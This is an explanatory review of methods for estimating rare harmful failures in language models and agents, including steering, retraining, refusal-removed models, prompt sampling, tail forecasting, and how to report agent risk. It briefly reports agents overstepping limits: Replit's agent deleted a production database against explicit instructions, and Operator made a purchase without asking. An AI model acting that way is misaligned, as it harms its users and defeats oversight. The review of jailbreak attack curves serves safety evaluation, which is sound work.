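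In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steer the model. They record its internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference between the two to its activations as it writes. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but makes the model less like the original. To keep it closer to the original, they blend in the original model's token probabilities and switch to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the test questions.

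They tested five small open models on 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it always chose the most likely token, but 74.0% at least once in 10,000 random samples. Importance sampling matched the rates from the 10,000 samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000.

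However, 10,000 samples are a weak reference for a rate that low, because they contain only one failure on average. With one failure, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%, so the comparison could easily miss a fivefold error.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered model instead of steering it. Training raises the chance of the failure, while a penalty keeps the model close to the original. They don't need examples of the failure, only a signal related to it. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and delete a database, the signal could be the probability of the delete command.

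They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. One group of events depended on whether certain tokens appeared in the text. For the rarest events in this group, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for training. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for these events averaged a factor of about 16, which is accurate enough to tell one in a billion from one in 100,000. However, the events were not safety failures, and the larger of the two models tested had only 2.6 billion parameters.

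### Sampling the prompts that cause failures

Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and let the answer vary. Wu and Hilton, whose 2024 paper on low-probability estimation inspired part of this research, vary the prompts at random and have the model always pick the most likely next token. They aim to estimate how often the model picks a particular token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same setting for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

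One of Wu and Hilton's approaches, importance sampling, is to search for prompts that produce the target token and weight each by how likely it was to come up. Another splits the model's final activation for each prompt into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then combines parts from different prompts. A thousand prompts give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original prompts did. The estimate is biased if the two parts are not independent. Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's tests, according to Pernice and Aranguri in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026).

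Kim and colleagues use importance sampling over prompts to estimate failure rates for complete answers rather than single tokens, although the failures they study are wrong answers to school maths problems, not harmful answers. They made about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing names and numbers. The failures clustered in a few versions. In one problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue.

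Kim and colleagues start by sampling all versions equally. They note which names and numbers appear in the failures, sample those more often, and repeat this ten times. They then weight each failure to correct for the uneven sampling. The method needs only the model's text, so it also works on commercial models.

The reduction in samples varied widely. On one problem, estimating Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failure rate took 156 times fewer samples when its answer was the majority vote of 16 attempts, but almost no fewer when it was the vote of four. Many of the other reductions were by a factor of between one and five. Voting removes random slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes on the same input nearly every time. If an agent's serious failures are more like random slips, this method will do little to reduce the number of samples needed.

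### Copying unfinished answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged. The evaluator has the model write many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the ones that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the others. Each answer has a weight, the share of the probability it represents, and copies divide the original's weight equally. If an unfinished answer represents 1% of the probability and the evaluator splits it into ten copies, each represents 0.1%. The copies then continue in different ways, and the evaluator adds up the weights of the answers that end in harm to estimate how likely harm is.

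The estimate is right on average however the evaluator chooses which unfinished answers to copy, but good choices make it more stable. Early in an answer there may be no harmful text to detect, so Liu and colleagues first group unfinished answers by the model's internal activations and later switch to a harmfulness score.

In one test, a tiny story-writing model produced toxic text in 12.4 of every million stories, a rate measured from over a million samples. Liu and colleagues ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples.

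| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, with one of the best settings | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| Method of Angell and colleagues | 16.7 | 37.2 |
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 12.4 | 29.4 |

Even with good settings, the standard deviation of a single steering estimate was larger than the rate itself, and steering was less stable than direct sampling. Steering did much better in Angell and colleagues' own tests. The worse result comes from a paper proposing a competing method, where steering may have been tuned less carefully, but it shows that an efficiency gain on one task may disappear on another.

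Copying has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of toxic text after generating the samples, which raised the true rate more than sixfold. Estimates from the steered model were then 58% too low, because it rarely produced the newly included failures. With its best settings, the copying method gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate.

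### Extending a line from a weakened model

Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a weakened version and measure how quickly failures disappear as the blend approaches the original. They used Qwen3 4B and a copy without the internal direction that produces refusals. At each token, they blend the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

blended logits = α × original + (1 − α) × weakened

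The search starts close to the original model, at α = 0.95, and moves towards the weakened model in steps of 0.05 until the blend complies with a harmful request at least half the time. It then moves back towards the original, with up to 100 runs per step, until no run complies. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α increases, and extending that line to α = 1 gives an estimate for the original model. For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line predicts about 0.03% for the original model.

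The "30× fewer" in the title refers to sorting prompts. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts that the model had refused 100 times in a row and predicted which ones would succeed at least once in 100,000 runs. They sorted the prompts as well as direct sampling did with 30 times as many runs. This result doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are, because a method can sort prompts perfectly even if every rate it gives is ten times too high. They also report beating importance sampling, but they drew those samples from the weakened model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

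Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, directly tested the accuracy of estimated failure rates. They move a safety-trained model's logits back toward their values before that training, and past them if necessary, until failures are common. They need failures from only one point on this path. For each failure, they calculate how fast the logarithm of its probability changes along the path. The average of these rates of change equals the slope of the log failure rate at that point, so one batch of answers gives both the failure rate and the slope.

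They tested Qwen3 8B, which they had trained to write secure code. A typical failure was comparing two secret tokens in a way that could leak information through timing. They estimated 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count. Each batch had 1,024 graded answers, plus a larger number of ungraded ones used to decide where on the path to measure. Direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of graded answers.

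They also reweighted the same failures by importance sampling. The table shows five of the harder cases. An estimate of 1 is exactly right. Coverage is the share of real failures whose code also appeared in the batch.

| Direct count, per 100,000 | Coverage | Extended line ÷ direct count | Reweighting ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
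| 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |

Reweighting worked well when the altered model failed in the same ways as the original. When it failed in different ways, the estimates were up to 77 times too low or 11 times too high, the same kinds of error as in the example with answers A and B. The evaluator can't calculate coverage without the direct count the method is supposed to replace, but a large gap between the two estimates is a warning.

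Extending the line can give a wrong estimate because the line may not be straight. Near the weakened model, the failure rate levels off as it approaches 100%, so a slope measured there is too shallow and the predicted failure rate is too high. The prediction can also be too low when a model has two ways to fail. The type that causes most failures in the weakened model may become rare quickly, while the other declines slowly and causes most failures in the original.

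### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A developer may have tested 1,000 prompts and want to know what will happen when users send 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the even higher ones that a larger set of prompts would contain.

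They first convert each probability to a score, s = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line:

ln(share of prompts above s) = a × s + b

Here a is negative. One prompt in n exceeds the score at which this share is 1/n, so that score is

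s(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, calculate s for a larger n, and convert it back to a probability. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The factor is then 4/6, and the forecast continues as follows.

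| Number of prompts | Probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

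The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least about 3.5, a factor of over 3,000.

The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one prompt would succeed when the model answered each prompt once, extrapolating from as few as 100 prompts to as many as 500,000. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

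Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from token probabilities but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Importance sampling could reduce the compute this version needs, and Angell and colleagues propose combining the two methods.

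### A method that needs only text

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., September 2026) presents a method that works through a commercial model's ordinary interface. The method uses a small open model to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts. Because the probability of every set of random numbers is known, the failure rate over these prompts is well defined.

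In one method, researchers send a model 1,000 prompts and keep the 10% that produce the most severe responses. They then make small changes to the numbers that represent those prompts to get new prompts whose responses are at least as severe. They repeat this until enough responses reach the target severity, then multiply together the share kept in each round and the share of the final set that reaches the target. If they keep 10% of the prompts twice and 30% of the final set reaches the target, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

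The failures in their tests were very long or repetitive responses, which waste computing time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they estimated that 0.034% of prompts led to a response of at least 20,000 tokens. This took 3,700 evaluations. Direct sampling with the same number would produce only about one such response. The figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" in the paper's abstract applies only to failures that occur on at least a tenth of prompts.

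The researchers compared their estimates with direct sampling in four cases and found good agreement, but they did not check their estimates for much rarer failures. The method also needs a severity score that rises gradually, such as response length. If a model either deletes a database or doesn't, the evaluator has no partial failures to build on.

### Guaranteed bounds

Most of these methods give no guarantee that the true rate is close to the estimate. Kim and colleagues publish confidence intervals, which they tested by repeating each estimate 100 times. But they report only the settings in which about 99% of the intervals contained the known rate. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate couldn't select settings this way.

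If an estimate is right on average and never negative, Markov's inequality gives a weak guarantee that it has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true rate. An evaluator who gets an estimate of 0.02% can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is above 0.001%. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often a model breaks its safety policy across a population of users, given the fraction who are attackers. It uses a stronger result, Ville's inequality, to limit how far its running estimate can rise at any stage of the test.

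A safety claim needs an upper limit on the failure rate, and limiting overestimates doesn't provide one. The altered model may hardly ever produce the original's main failure, as in the example with answer B. The evaluator can protect against this by drawing some samples from the original distribution, as Kim and colleagues do. If a tenth of n samples come from the original and none of the n fail, the 95% upper bound is about 3/(0.1 × n). This bound holds however badly the evaluator chose the other samples, but it is ten times as high as the bound from n ordinary runs. The methods need fewer runs only because they assume something about where the failures are, so without such assumptions they can't guarantee a tighter bound than direct sampling.

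### What access each method needs

| Method | What varies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) or retraining (Yang and colleagues) | Answers to one prompt | Model weights |
| Copying unfinished answers (Liu and colleagues) | Answers to one prompt | Internal activations |
| Extending a line (Pernice and Aranguri; Reichherzer and colleagues) | Answers to one prompt or a set of prompts | Token probabilities of two versions of the model |
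| Low-probability estimation (Wu and Hilton) | Prompts | Model weights |
| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Prompts | Token probabilities, or text at a higher cost |
| Learning which prompts fail (Kim and colleagues) | Prompts | Text |
| Keeping the most severe tenth (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts | Text |

A developer can use any of these methods on its own models. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model can use only the last two and the expensive version of forecasting. No published study has tested either of the last two on harmful answers.

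### Estimating a rate or searching for the worst case

Red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, instead search for prompts that make a rare failure as likely as possible, or train the model to produce it. Jones and colleagues object that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use. It can also miss common ones if it is misdirected or gets stuck.

Suppose users send a billion prompts a day. A red team finds a strange prompt that makes the model fail half the time, but a user would type it by chance only once in a trillion prompts. That prompt would cause about one failure every five and a half years. Suppose also that an ordinary kind of request makes up 1% of traffic, and the model fails on it once in 100,000 times. That causes 100 failures a day. The red team could easily miss the second problem, because no single prompt looks dangerous.

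The strange prompt is the greater threat when misuse is deliberate, because an attacker who knows it will send it on purpose. If someone publishes it, thousands of people may do the same, so its rate among past prompts is little help in predicting how often it will be sent. Searching for such prompts is therefore a better way to find out what attackers can do, while estimating a rate is better for accidents in ordinary use.

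An estimated failure rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. When Eshra and colleagues used a different open model to generate the prompts, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100, and they warn against reading their results as rates in real use. Rewording a question can also change the estimate. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking variations of each question, with no attempt to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Even a precise estimate for the original question would have been almost useless for predicting what users would see.

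Estimates can also make a search for failures more efficient. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether a red team should generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with a better one. The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the option that was better in most settings would have been right 54% of the time. When the options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

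### Agents that work for many steps

None of these studies tested its method on an agent that uses tools over many steps. Yang and colleagues designed theirs with agents in mind but used models that only write text. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations with several turns but test neither. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that their line could predict the result of any pass/fail test, including a long attack, but they tried it only on single replies.

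Long runs are a particular problem for importance sampling, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model gives every token a probability just 1% higher than the altered model does, the weight is 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. In practice the differences partly cancel, but a few runs can still end up with nearly all the weight. Blending in some of the original model at every token, as Angell and colleagues do, doesn't solve this, because even with an equal blend the weight can at most double at each token, which allows weights of up to 2^100 after 100 tokens.

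If a website or program responds to an action in the same way whichever model took it, the probability of that response cancels out of the weight. The evaluator still needs an environment that responds realistically to an agent that misbehaves far more than usual. Copying unfinished runs is harder still, because each copy needs its own files, accounts and servers in exactly the same state.

Cost is also a problem. AISI paid $85 for a long run with Claude Opus 4.6. One of Reichherzer and colleagues' batches contains 1,024 graded answers, and if each were an agent run at that price, the batch would cost about $87,000. That is far less than millions of direct runs would cost, but too much to repeat for every kind of failure.

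An evaluator could keep the weights under control by altering the agent only at steps where it might do something irreversible, such as deleting files or sending money. The original model would take all the other steps, so those would not affect the weight. Angell and colleagues do something similar within a single answer by steering only the first few tokens. The evaluator would have to know in advance where the agent makes dangerous decisions, and would miss any failure that began elsewhere.

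## How to report the tail in a safety claim for an agent

Suppose a developer tests an agent on 50,000 different tasks, sampled from the work that customers will give it. On 30 tasks the agent fails severely, for example by paying the wrong supplier, and each failure costs about $10,000 to fix. It never fails in the worst way the developer can think of, such as wiping a company's database and its backups, which would cost about $10 million.

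If customers give this agent a million tasks a month, a failure rate of 0.06% means about 600 severe failures a month, which would cost $6 million. The worst kind of failure never occurred in the test, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.006% on its rate at 95% confidence. There could therefore be up to 60 of these a month, which would cost $600 million. The developer could truthfully advertise the agent as 99.94% safe, but that figure doesn't reflect the kind of failure that accounts for nearly all of the possible cost.

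### What the claim has to state

A reader can calculate these monthly figures only if the developer states how it ran the test and how much people will use the agent.

| What to state | In this example |
|---|---|
| Harmful event and severity | Severe: about $10,000 to put right. Worst kind: about $10 million |
| Unit | One task, from the request to the agent's last action |
| Tasks and trials | 50,000 different tasks, one trial each |
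| Cause | The agent's own mistakes, with no attacker |
| Safeguards | On, as customers will have them |
| Grader | Caught all planted failures; people confirmed all 30 flags |
| Exposure | One million tasks a month |

The choice of unit can greatly change the failure rate. If a task takes 20 turns on average and a session contains ten tasks, 30 failures in 50,000 tasks amount to 0.003% of turns, 0.06% of tasks and about 0.6% of sessions. An agent that takes twice as many turns to do the same work also halves its rate per turn without preventing any harm.

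*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two changed outside systems, one by renaming an account and the other by sending a message to the wrong person. These two mattered far more than the other 96, so for long runs it is worth reporting failures per outside change as well as per task.

Wang and colleagues also had Claude read 95 failed runs and mark where each error began. The median error began 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between an error beginning and becoming visible was 67% of the run. Anyone calculating an error rate per turn may therefore attribute errors to the wrong turns.

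The number of different tasks matters most for failures that nobody saw. If the worst failure happens only on a few unusual tasks, running 500 tasks 100 times each without seeing it would show only that such tasks make up less than 0.6% of the work. That would allow 6,000 failures a month instead of 60.

The cause of a failure may lie outside the model. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs from one public collection, a content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A better model wouldn't fix this, and a customer who uses different software might never see it.

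If the grader had caught only 60% of planted failures, the estimate would rise from 600 to 1,000 severe failures a month, and the bound on the worst kind from 60 to 100. Developers may want to lower the estimate by assuming that customers' staff will catch most mistakes before they do harm. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, says that a risk figure based on an assumed success rate for human review should be reported as conditional on that assumption. A developer who expects staff to catch 90% of severe failures should publish the original estimate of 600 a month as well as the reduced estimate of 60.

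### Rates, worst tasks and attack curves

The claim should include an interval around the best estimate of 600 severe failures a month. For 30 failures in 50,000 tasks, the exact 95% interval is 0.040% to 0.086%, or about 400 to 860 failures a month. Even if the true rate were 0.06%, the monthly count would vary between about 550 and 650 by chance, so a customer shouldn't treat a month with 640 failures as a sign that the agent has got worse.

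A safety claim should also break down the average by type of task. Suppose that 5% of the tasks give the agent administrator access and that most of the failures occur in those tasks.

| Type of task | Tasks tested | Severe failures | Rate | Expected per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator access | 2,500 | 25 | 1% | 500 |
| Ordinary access | 47,500 | 5 | 0.01% | 100 |

If customers come to trust the agent and double the share of tasks with administrator access to 10%, the expected number of severe failures rises to about 1,100 a month, even though the agent and the test are unchanged. A customer who sees the table can remove most of the risk by withholding administrator access.

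Evaluators who run each task several times can list the tasks with the highest failure rates. These rates are usually too high, because tasks make the list partly by chance. If an agent has a 1% failure rate on each of 1,000 tasks and gets ten trials at each, about four tasks will show two or more failures, an apparent rate of at least 20%. Evaluators should rerun the worst tasks and publish the rates from the new trials.

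Multiplying a rate by exposure works for accidents but not for attacks, because nobody knows how many attackers there will be or how long each will persist. For attacks, the developer should publish a curve of success rate against number of attempts for each kind of work, with and without safeguards. These conditions made a large difference for Claude Opus 4.6. Without safeguards, attackers breached it on 78.6% of computer-use targets within 200 attempts. According to VentureBeat, safeguards lowered that figure to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment 200 attempts never succeeded, even without safeguards.

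VentureBeat found in early 2026 that Anthropic published these breakdowns, but that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 and Google's card for Gemini 3 did not include them. OpenAI has since published results for GPT-6 Astra that show its resistance to jailbreaks by attack budget.

### Quantiles and the average of the worst few percent

Finance has standard measures for rare, large losses, and several recent papers apply them to agents. The 95% quantile, also called value at risk, is the smallest cost that at least 95% of tasks do not exceed. The average of the worst 5%, called conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the mean cost of the most expensive 5% of tasks. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) estimates it for the worst 10% by running 100 episodes, sorting them by cost and averaging the ten highest:

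CVaR (worst 10%) ≈ (sum of the ten highest costs) / 10

Here are three agents that each attempt 100 tasks and do $1,000 of damage in total.

| Agent | Damage | Mean | 95% quantile | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 on every task | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| B | $200 on each of five tasks | $10 | $0 | $200 |
| C | $1,000 on one task | $10 | $0 | $200 |

The three agents are equally safe by the mean. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) objects to average cost because a failure with a tiny probability adds little to the average even when it is severe. The 95% quantile is even worse because it makes A look the most dangerous of the three. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that value at risk limits how often losses exceed a certain level but doesn't measure how large they are when they do.

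The average of the worst 5% of tasks separates A from B and C, but it doesn't distinguish B from C. When fewer than 5% of tasks cause any damage, this average equals the overall mean divided by 0.05. In the 50,000-task test, severe failures cost an average of $6 per task, so the average of the worst 5% is $120. That figure makes the agent look harmless, even though each severe failure costs $10,000. The average of the worst 0.1%, or 50 tasks, is $6,000.

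The choice of tail percentage can make the same agent's losses look small or large, much as the choice of k affects pass@k. *READY or Not* proposes that the evaluator set the percentage, the definition of loss, the acceptable limit and the confidence level before looking at the results. If the sample then contains too few bad outcomes for a precise upper bound, the evaluator should report "insufficient evidence" and keep the limit unchanged.

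Even 50,000 tasks may be too few to estimate the tail when they produce 30 severe failures and none of the worst kind. A single $10 million failure would have raised the average loss on the worst 0.1% of tasks from $6,000 to $206,000. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a method meant to make better use of a limited number of model calls. The method starts with a small uniform test, identifies which steps contribute most to the uncertainty in the tail estimate, and uses most of the remaining calls on those steps.

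For most claims about agents, counts at each severity level, with upper bounds, are a safer basis than an average of observed losses such as CVaR. Counts don't require anyone to assign a numerical loss to a leaked medical record, and a count of zero still has an upper bound, whereas an average leaves out any loss that didn't occur in the test. CVaR is useful when losses have a natural scale, such as money in an accounts department, and the test has produced many of them. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* reports CVaR alongside task performance, because an agent can also reduce its losses by doing no work.

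### One score or a profile

Rabanser and colleagues, who use twelve metrics, acknowledge that a single success rate is easy to calculate and compare, and gives developers a clear target. A single score also makes it harder for developers to avoid blame, because a developer who publishes twelve numbers can advertise the ones that improved, and few customers will notice one that got worse.

A single score can't show what kind of failure occurred. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted an entire production database, although its instructions explicitly forbade such changes. Some months earlier, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without asking. A success rate would count each of these as one failure. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics for severity, rule-breaking and sensitivity to wording could have revealed these weaknesses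 before release. That is plausible, but matching metrics to known accidents is much easier than predicting new ones.

A profile is also necessary because, as Wang and colleagues point out, good qualities can conflict. For example, stopping may keep an agent safe but leaves the task undone.

A developer can keep most of the benefits of a single score by setting a separate limit for each severity level and reporting whether the agent meets all of them. Rabanser and colleagues similarly treat safety as a set of "hard constraints" that good results elsewhere can't offset. A short headline for the example agent could be "About 600 severe failures per million tasks (400 to 860), and at most 60 of the worst kind, at 95% confidence."

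### What safety frameworks and the EU Code ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (online edition by the Future of Life Institute) applies to the most advanced models. The chapter covers large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, so an agent that pays the wrong supplier would normally fall outside it.

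The chapter requires developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but the estimates can be in words. Its examples of acceptable estimates include "moderate" and a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. Developers must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and apply a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and for safeguards that attackers get around. They must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities or risk estimates. The chapter doesn't set an acceptable failure rate or a number of trials.

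It requires evaluators to have enough computing power to rerun tests. It also requires evaluations to be as accurate as scientifically possible, and gives large samples, measures of statistical power and repeated runs under different conditions as examples of how to show this, so a developer could try other ways.

Developers must give the EU's AI Office all relevant evaluation results, explain how they ran and scored each test, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. Five samples are very unlikely to include a rare failure. If the failure rate is 0.06%, there is a 99.7% chance that all five samples are free of failures. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and developers must also hand over any other runs that are important for understanding a risk.

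The chapter also requires developers to describe the conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold. Such a description would be useful in any claim about an agent. The developer in the example could state that its estimate of 600 failures no longer applies if more than 10% of tasks involve administrator access.

Companies' own frameworks rarely contain a failure rate. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises measurable thresholds for capabilities, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that, for example, their models won't carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. It explains that AI is developing too fast for the deciding evaluations to be specified in detail beforehand. Google DeepMind (2025) says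 its process includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

xAI was an exception. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

These limits are easy to check, but the first leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes xAI for not specifying whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. A model could also meet the limit by answering every question 4% of the time, and someone who asked the same question 20 times would then have a 56% chance of getting an answer. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June, no longer gives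 a number in its risk-acceptance section, which refers instead to risk tiers and "appropriate safety margins".

### Who should set the acceptable rate

A test can estimate how often an agent fails, but at present it is mostly the developer who decides what failure rate is acceptable. Under the EU Code, developers define their own tiers and justify them to the AI Office. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Developers know their models best, but they also profit from releasing them, and much of the harm would fall on other people.

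Anthropic states in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. A customer is well placed to set the limit on harm that stays within its own company, because it knows how much damage a mistake would do and who will check the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University recommend minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before deployment, with stricter ones for agents that work without human review. A customer can't reasonably accept a risk on behalf of strangers, so a public body should set limits on harms such as cyberattacks.

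Whoever sets the limit has to weigh the cost of a false alarm, which delays a safe agent, against the cost of a missed danger. Let D be the cost of delaying a safe agent, L the loss from releasing a dangerous one, and P the probability that this agent is dangerous. Holding it back is the better choice if P × L is greater than (1 − P) × D, or

P > D / (D + L)

If a delay costs $10 million and a missed danger costs $990 million, the developer should hold the agent back whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. If the two costs were equal, the cut-off would be 50%. The probability of danger depends on what the evaluator knew before the test as well as on the test results, so a 95% confidence level does not mean that it is 5%. Still, a large potential loss is a good reason to require a higher confidence level. Going from 95% to 99% raises the bound on the worst kind of failure in the example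 from 60 to 92 a month.

A larger test makes a safe agent more likely to pass, while an unsafe agent remains unlikely to pass. Suppose the limit is 1,000 severe failures per million tasks, and an agent passes only if the upper end of its 95% interval is below that. An agent whose true rate is 600 per million is safe by this standard, but it has only a 5% chance of passing a test of 5,000 tasks, because a single failure is enough to reject it. With 50,000 tasks, its chance of passing rises to 88%. An agent exactly at the limit has less than a 3% chance of passing either test. This rule gives a developer with a safe agent good reason to pay for the larger test. If the rule used only the best estimate, an agent exactly at the limit would pass about half the time, however many tasks the developer ran.
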